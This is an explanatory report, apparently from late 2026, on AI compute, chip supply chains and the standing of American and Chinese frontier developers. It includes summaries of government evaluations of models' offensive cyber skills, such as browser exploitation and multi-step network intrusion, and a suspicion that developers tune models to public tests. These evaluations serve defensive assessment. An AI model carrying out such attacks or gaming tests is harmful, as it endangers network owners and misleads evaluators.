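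Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally permitted until recently. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. It could remove a large part of China's supply, but ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it.

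Even on the broadest count, China has far less compute than the US. An IFP study, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, put the compute available to China in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e. That includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e of foreign cloud capacity. Google alone owned more than this total ten months earlier. IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with about 65% of it from American-designed chips.

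### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap soon

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than about 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Feith cites a lower IFP estimate of 1% to 2% of total US output.

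Much of Huawei's production has also depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic) from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for generating long outputs.

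Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which limits many inference tasks, its output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, so H100e somewhat understate what its chips could do. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provide would raise Huawei's H100e output to only 11% of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about two-thirds of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

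The data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the present gap. Huawei's 81,000 H100e there amount to 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated how much power the chips at Horinger can draw by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, which indicates how much heat the buildings can remove. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports an estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. This is plausible, since the site's electrical substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The supply of chips limits its growth, since Inner Mongolia has abundant electricity.

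### Suppliers outside the United States and China

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on other countries to make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines to produce logic dies in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory in a single, densely wired package.

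Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the concentration of these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the effective number, or how many equal-sized participants would produce the same score.

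| Market | HHI | Effective number | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Mostly US companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | 1.0 | China |

The score for gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is based on countries' shares, whereas the others are based on companies' shares. TSMC's share of nearly 90% accounts for almost the whole packaging score, because 90 squared is 8,100.

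These markets give the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea leverage over both powers. If one of them stopped supplying American companies, existing data centres would keep working, but the stock of chips would quickly fall below its planned level. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, a year without any production would leave the world with only 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. China is already partly cut off. Without EUV machines, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of the advanced chips SMIC makes work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

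Using this leverage would hurt the suppliers, since they need American customers and technology. US export controls cover chips made with American inputs and technology (C4ADS, 2026), which lets Washington restrict what a factory in Taiwan sells to China. Taiwan also has to consider its security. Its chip industry is supposed to deter a Chinese attack, which would cut off supplies that China needs. Lawfare points out that this protection may weaken as US controls deny China the best Taiwanese chips.

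A war would harm everyone who depends on those factories. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US-Chinese conflict over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Epoch AI modelled both a Taiwan shock and a break in US-Chinese trade, and found that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in semiconductor supplies.

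China has leverage over chipmaking through the minerals at the start of the supply chain. It holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Akimitsu argues that higher mineral prices would barely affect the cost of a chip, because a chip contains very little of each mineral, but that losing the supply altogether could stop production.

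Other countries could reduce this dependence by building refineries, because reserves are much less concentrated than refining. China's dependence on foreign lithography may last longer. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies probably won't produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If the US and China agreed before then to limit the world's supply of AI chips, they would need the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, or would have to put enough pressure on those countries' companies to manage without their governments' help.

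## The American developers

According to Epoch AI, five American developers probably have more compute than any others in the world: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that used to be the company xAI. All five can afford to keep trying to build a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest-scoring models, but they own almost none of the chips they use.

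### Compute at the end of 2025 and since

Epoch AI estimated how much compute each developer was using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column of the table is the best available indicator of growth in 2026.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | About $50 billion committed for the year |
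| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | About $19 billion spent by the end of September |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | No separate figure |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.7 gigawatts across SpaceX in September, some of it rented out |

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill, gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents, so the power-based estimate is fairly reliable.

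The Anthropic estimate is weaker. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI, as a rival, may be biased. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, though Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon was running about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at a single campus in Indiana. With the chips Anthropic rented elsewhere, a total above a million H100e is plausible.

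Google and Meta own their chips but also use them for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many to outside customers. Neither company publishes the share of its chips that goes to its AI laboratory. Google DeepMind could therefore have had far more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending in 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, a little under 60% of OpenAI's budget. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

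Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this implies roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, because newer chips do more per watt. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, more than all five developers combined used a year earlier. The two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their fleets grew a third faster than the world's total, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

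### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

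OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index's test of scientific research workflows. It is the first model the company has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement (InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)). In the spring, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, when its revenue was $2 billion a month, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. It rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added contracts with Google and Amazon.

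Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026)). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this. Anthropic may have little room to cut this spending if sales disappoint. Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic used (reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)).

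Anthropic still spends most of its compute budget on building models. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement and as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research.

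DeepMind depends least on other companies. Google designs its own chips, owns more compute than anyone else and can pay for research out of its search engine's profits. Even so, it rents extra capacity from SpaceX for a reported $920 million a month. DeepMind has had more trouble with its models. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and then abandoned it, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. An analyst quoted there estimated that a training run for such a model costs up to $400 million. Google can easily afford that, but it also lost months. It does have an advantage in distribution, because its models run inside products with more than a billion users each. That would help if models turn out to need to learn on the job.

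### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta's position has improved since the spring, when it had no cutting-edge general-purpose model. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 as a coding agent, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows. But the model was weaker across the full range of tests. In late October Meta's Muse Wonder scored nine points below Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

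Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Mark Zuckerberg has since promised Meta's AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and the company has signed large rental contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta has the money and the chips but lacks a model that matches the leading ones outside coding.

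SpaceXAI is harder to classify, because its Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work in October, but most of the division's income comes from renting out data centres. Its tenants include Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, and $16.4 billion of its capital spending went to AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

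SpaceX rents all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using in December 2025, and SpaceX has been building quickly to replace that capacity. SpaceX's total capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. SpaceX could return to full-scale model building by keeping more of its chips for itself, but it would lose the rent on them.

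### Tenants and landlords

A laboratory that owns no chips may seem to be an extension of the company whose chips it uses. On that view, a list of independent developers would include the owners of those chips instead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). That is about $5 billion, or roughly half of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter. The payments could reach $3.1 billion a month from December, but Anthropic can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once fixed periods expire in January and March 2027. Ending them would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue and leave Anthropic searching for chips in a very tight market.

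Anthropic has also spread its future purchases across several suppliers, committing about $161 billion to equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. It relied more on a single supplier at the end of 2025, since Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of its fleet's power use. No single supplier could now stop its work permanently, though two or three acting together might.

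Google plays an unusually large part in Anthropic's growth. Google and Amazon have invested in the company, and they and Microsoft sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's expansion. About $15 billion of it pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the company renting the buildings on Anthropic's behalf stops paying.

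The other $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected portion, which is also repaid last. Anthropic therefore didn't need the purchase price up front, but it needed a richer company's guarantee to borrow so much so cheaply.

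OpenAI and Anthropic should each count as an independent organisation that could build a fully automating system, because they employ the researchers, train the models and decide what to try next. If Amazon took back the chips Anthropic uses, it would still need a model and a team to match Anthropic's. A compute supplier should count separately only if it is also a serious developer, as Google is. Oracle and CoreWeave supply compute that is essential to OpenAI, but they do not train frontier models.

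Any finished system would need chips owned by cloud companies to run at scale. These companies therefore matter more when counting the organisations that could stop such a system than when counting those that could build one. A government could order Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave to switch off the chips OpenAI rents from them, and this would not require OpenAI's cooperation.

### The second rank

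Of the other American companies that have some of what a developer needs, Amazon and Microsoft have the most. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the combined 2026 capital spending of the five hyperscalers, which include these two, at nearly $700 billion. Amazon released a model called Ergo in December 2026. Neither company had a model among the top four on the Intelligence Index in November, so neither has yet shown that it can train a leading one. Epoch AI does not know how much compute their internal teams have but thinks it could be a lot. Either company could probably join the leading group faster than a start-up could, especially if it rented fewer chips to others, though it would then lose income from some of the industry's best customers.

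Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips and could easily obtain compute. It released small free models for personal computers in October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, but it lacks a leading general-purpose model. Trying to build one would also mean competing with its largest customers.

Safe Superintelligence lacks compute. The $3 billion it had raised by November 2025 would rent about 170,000 H100e for one year at $2 an hour each, with nothing left for salaries. Anthropic now spends more than $3 billion on compute and infrastructure every month. Safe Superintelligence belongs on the list only if Sutskever, its co-founder, is right that a new idea could make up for having so much less compute.

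Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has released models, including a lower-cost one in November. Reflection AI has secured chips from SpaceX. Neither company has yet shown it can match the leading developers' models, and both would need far more money to run experiments at their scale.

Rich companies can also stop competing in AI. According to Birchtree's *How cooked is Gemini?* (2026), Apple did so earlier that year and adopted Google's Gemini.

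### Whether two companies have pulled away

In September 2026 Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. Alberto relied mainly on the Navier–Stokes solution, but also cited revenue and test scores. Another writer, Max Kan, had concluded in August that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab". Birchtree thought this premature, because Google could release something impressive at any time.

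Google took first place on the Intelligence Index in October with Gemini 4 Carbon, but Anthropic and OpenAI both passed it within three weeks. Google had also been well ahead in November 2025, according to Mint's *How Google finally leapfrogged rivals with new Gemini rollout*, but was nearly tied with the other two in January. The lead has changed too often for anyone to be confident that a few months of weak releases put a company out of contention.

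The results also vary by task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores from the launch of Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
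| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with a stronger model, so the table understates OpenAI's current position. Google's lead on business workflows matters here because that test is the closest of the three to ordinary office work.

The five-point gap between Google and Anthropic on the Intelligence Index may amount to only two or three months of progress. OpenAI gained five points between GPT-6 Astra, which came out by early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If Meta has not improved on its October score of about 50, it is much further behind, trailing the leader by about 15 points.

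The index is an unreliable guide. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 66 and GPT-6 Astra scored 61. By late October, after Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests, Fable 5.1 scored 49 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Models with high scores may also do less well in daily use. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did worse at their own coding tasks than on public tests, although Google denied that it was underperforming and other employees thought it had caught up.

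The Remote Labor Index is a test closer to full automation, but it covers fewer companies. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Progress is fast, since the best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out, but Fable 5 still failed on more than five projects in six. The developers of both models have since released better ones.

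The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from other developers is their combined annualised revenue, which rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026). They have certainly pulled away from other companies that depend on selling models. But Google and Meta don't need that income to keep competing, because their older businesses can pay for research. Judged by released models, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and SpaceXAI close on some tasks.

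Unreleased models could change that ranking in either direction. Companies never release some models and at first offer others to only a few customers. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google initially limited the model to selected security companies. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model to be rated "high", but an internal model could have reached that level months earlier. A laboratory that uses a stronger model for its own research could be further ahead than its products suggest. Internal models can also disappoint, as Gemini 3.5 Pro evidently did, and outsiders usually learn of a failure only through leaks. Because a company can publish a mathematical breakthrough and keep quiet about an abandoned training run, the public evidence probably makes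 internal models look better than they are.

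## The Chinese developers

The best Chinese models of 2026 have matched American models that were about three to eight months old, depending on the test. Three start-ups, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek, trained the models that testers have examined most closely. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have much larger businesses to pay for their research. All six have far less compute than their American rivals.

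### The six main companies

The revenue figures in the table are annualised from recent sales and come from an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, which 张 summarises in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. For ByteDance and Alibaba, the figures mainly cover sales of access to models, not all their AI revenue.

| Developer | Main model in 2026 | Annualised AI revenue | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
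| ByteDance | Doubao | $4 billion | Advertising |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | $2.4 billion | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | $1.8 billion | Hong Kong stock market |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1 billion | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | $1 billion | Its founder's hedge fund, then other investors |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | No estimate | WeChat, games and advertising |

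Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but saves computation by using only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for any request. Moonshot reports that two other design changes, both described in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning extra compute and data into capability.

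Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. Z.ai has reportedly had to postpone releases since losing access to some of the advanced chips it was renting elsewhere in Asia. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, and the company is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips. It is also preparing to list in Shanghai at a reported valuation of $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

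Alibaba is the closest to Google in its position, because it has a cloud business and its own AI chips as well as models. It also has better access to data centres abroad than Tencent, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max.

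ByteDance has the most users, with about 380 million people using its Doubao chatbot each month. Its cloud division processed nearly half of the tokens that models on China's public clouds handled in 2025. It also accounts for more of this year's growth in planned Chinese AI spending than any other company. Tencent spent less in 2025 because it could not get enough chips, but its spending has since recovered. In July 2026, one of its models was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers. All five were Chinese (Fortune, 2026), which may be due as much to low prices as to quality.

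Other companies could join these six. The food-delivery company Meituan has trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February, according to Fortune (2026). MiniMax earns about $800 million a year, and Xiaomi also had a model in OpenRouter's top five. As early as November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier.

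Epoch AI's estimates of compute by developer cover only the five American laboratories, so outsiders can't rank the Chinese companies in the same way. Spending gives a rough idea of the difference in scale between the two countries. Rhodium Group expects 13 Chinese companies, including the large cloud and telecoms firms, to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 17% of the $800 billion it expects for American data centres. The Chinese start-ups are major customers of the country's large cloud companies, so like OpenAI and Anthropic they depend on suppliers that also compete with them.

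### How far behind their models are

Analysts usually measure the capability lag by finding an older American model that scores about the same as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, did this with Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and later on GLM-5.2. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers skills used in cyberattacks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores proprietary models had already achieved.

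| Source | Skills | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average for the best open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

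The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them use private tasks. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

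*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected this of Kimi K3, which had excellent scores but seemed brittle. Easy tests also hide differences, because two models that score nearly 100% look equal even if one is much better at harder problems.

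CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore have had about a 93% chance.

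CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. But CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI and the British institute also both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on at least some cyber tasks.

Kimi K3 shows how much the apparent gap between Chinese and American models can depend on the test. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Moonshot released K3 only ten weeks later and that the model rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not settle whether China was still behind in cyber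 skills.

The two governments' institutes then tested K3 together in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When given 41 flaws in a web browser's software to exploit, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it was dangerous despite trailing the American models.

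A short lag in time can also go with a large gap in scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, but 18 points behind it on the Intelligence Index. It scored only two points less than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was already on sale in September. The American companies improved so much in the autumn that a model a few months out of date was many points behind.

These measurements differ on whether the lag is growing. On Epoch AI's general index, it rose from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four in May 2026. CAISI's results in May also suggested that the gap was widening, but it held steady on Artificial Analysis's index. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The gap was probably smallest around the end of 2024. That December, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a set of tests compiled by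 SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* puts the low point at the release of DeepSeek R1 a month later.

Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. They leave out Qwen4-Max, so China's lag could be shorter than they estimate if Alibaba's claims are right. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

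The gap between Chinese models and unreleased American ones is probably larger than any of these figures. In CAISI's July tests GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, the browser test on which K3 also did poorly. GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%, so GLM-5.2 trailed it by nearly twice as many points as it trailed GPT-5.5. Public benchmarks do not include models that a company keeps entirely to itself. If an American laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, a Chinese developer seven months behind the laboratory's released models is ten months behind its unreleased ones, unless the Chinese developer holds back its own models for as long.

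Results on private tests are the better guide to full automation, because most jobs consist of tasks that no developer has specifically trained for. These results suggest that Chinese developers are roughly six to ten months behind released American models, rather than three or four.

### What they earn

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, about 10% of the roughly $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The six are MiniMax and all the companies in the table except Tencent. Rhodium Group's separate estimate, which also includes the video company Kuaishou, was $10.7 billion. The two estimates differ more for individual companies. For example, Rhodium's estimate for DeepSeek is only about $500 million.

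Low prices are part of the reason, and open weights make them hard to raise. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in August 2026 and published its weights at the same time. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to the model, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use of the model grew. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

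Consumer apps have not made up for this. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom about 6% paid, and the app business had a gross margin of 4.7%. Moonshot is trying to earn more from its open models. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly asked American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from the model.

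Sales are growing fast from a low base. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to Rhodium figures in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot also raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from investors in the first eight months of 2026, roughly twenty times as much as in all of 2025. That is still slightly less than Anthropic alone is likely to spend on compute and infrastructure in 2026.

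The start-ups therefore depend on investors staying optimistic. In August, Moonshot's valuation was about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek's 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, that closed laboratories can also use feedback from their users to train better models. If he is right, a company that gives its models away loses income as well as some of the information it needs to improve them.

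ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can subsidise AI from their other businesses, as Google and Meta do, but their cash is limited. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in.

### Whether one of them could build the full system

China evidently has the necessary researchers. Between November 2025 and July 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai each released a model that was the best Chinese or open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's results. The skill is therefore spread across several teams, and China would not lose it if one of them broke up or lost its leader.

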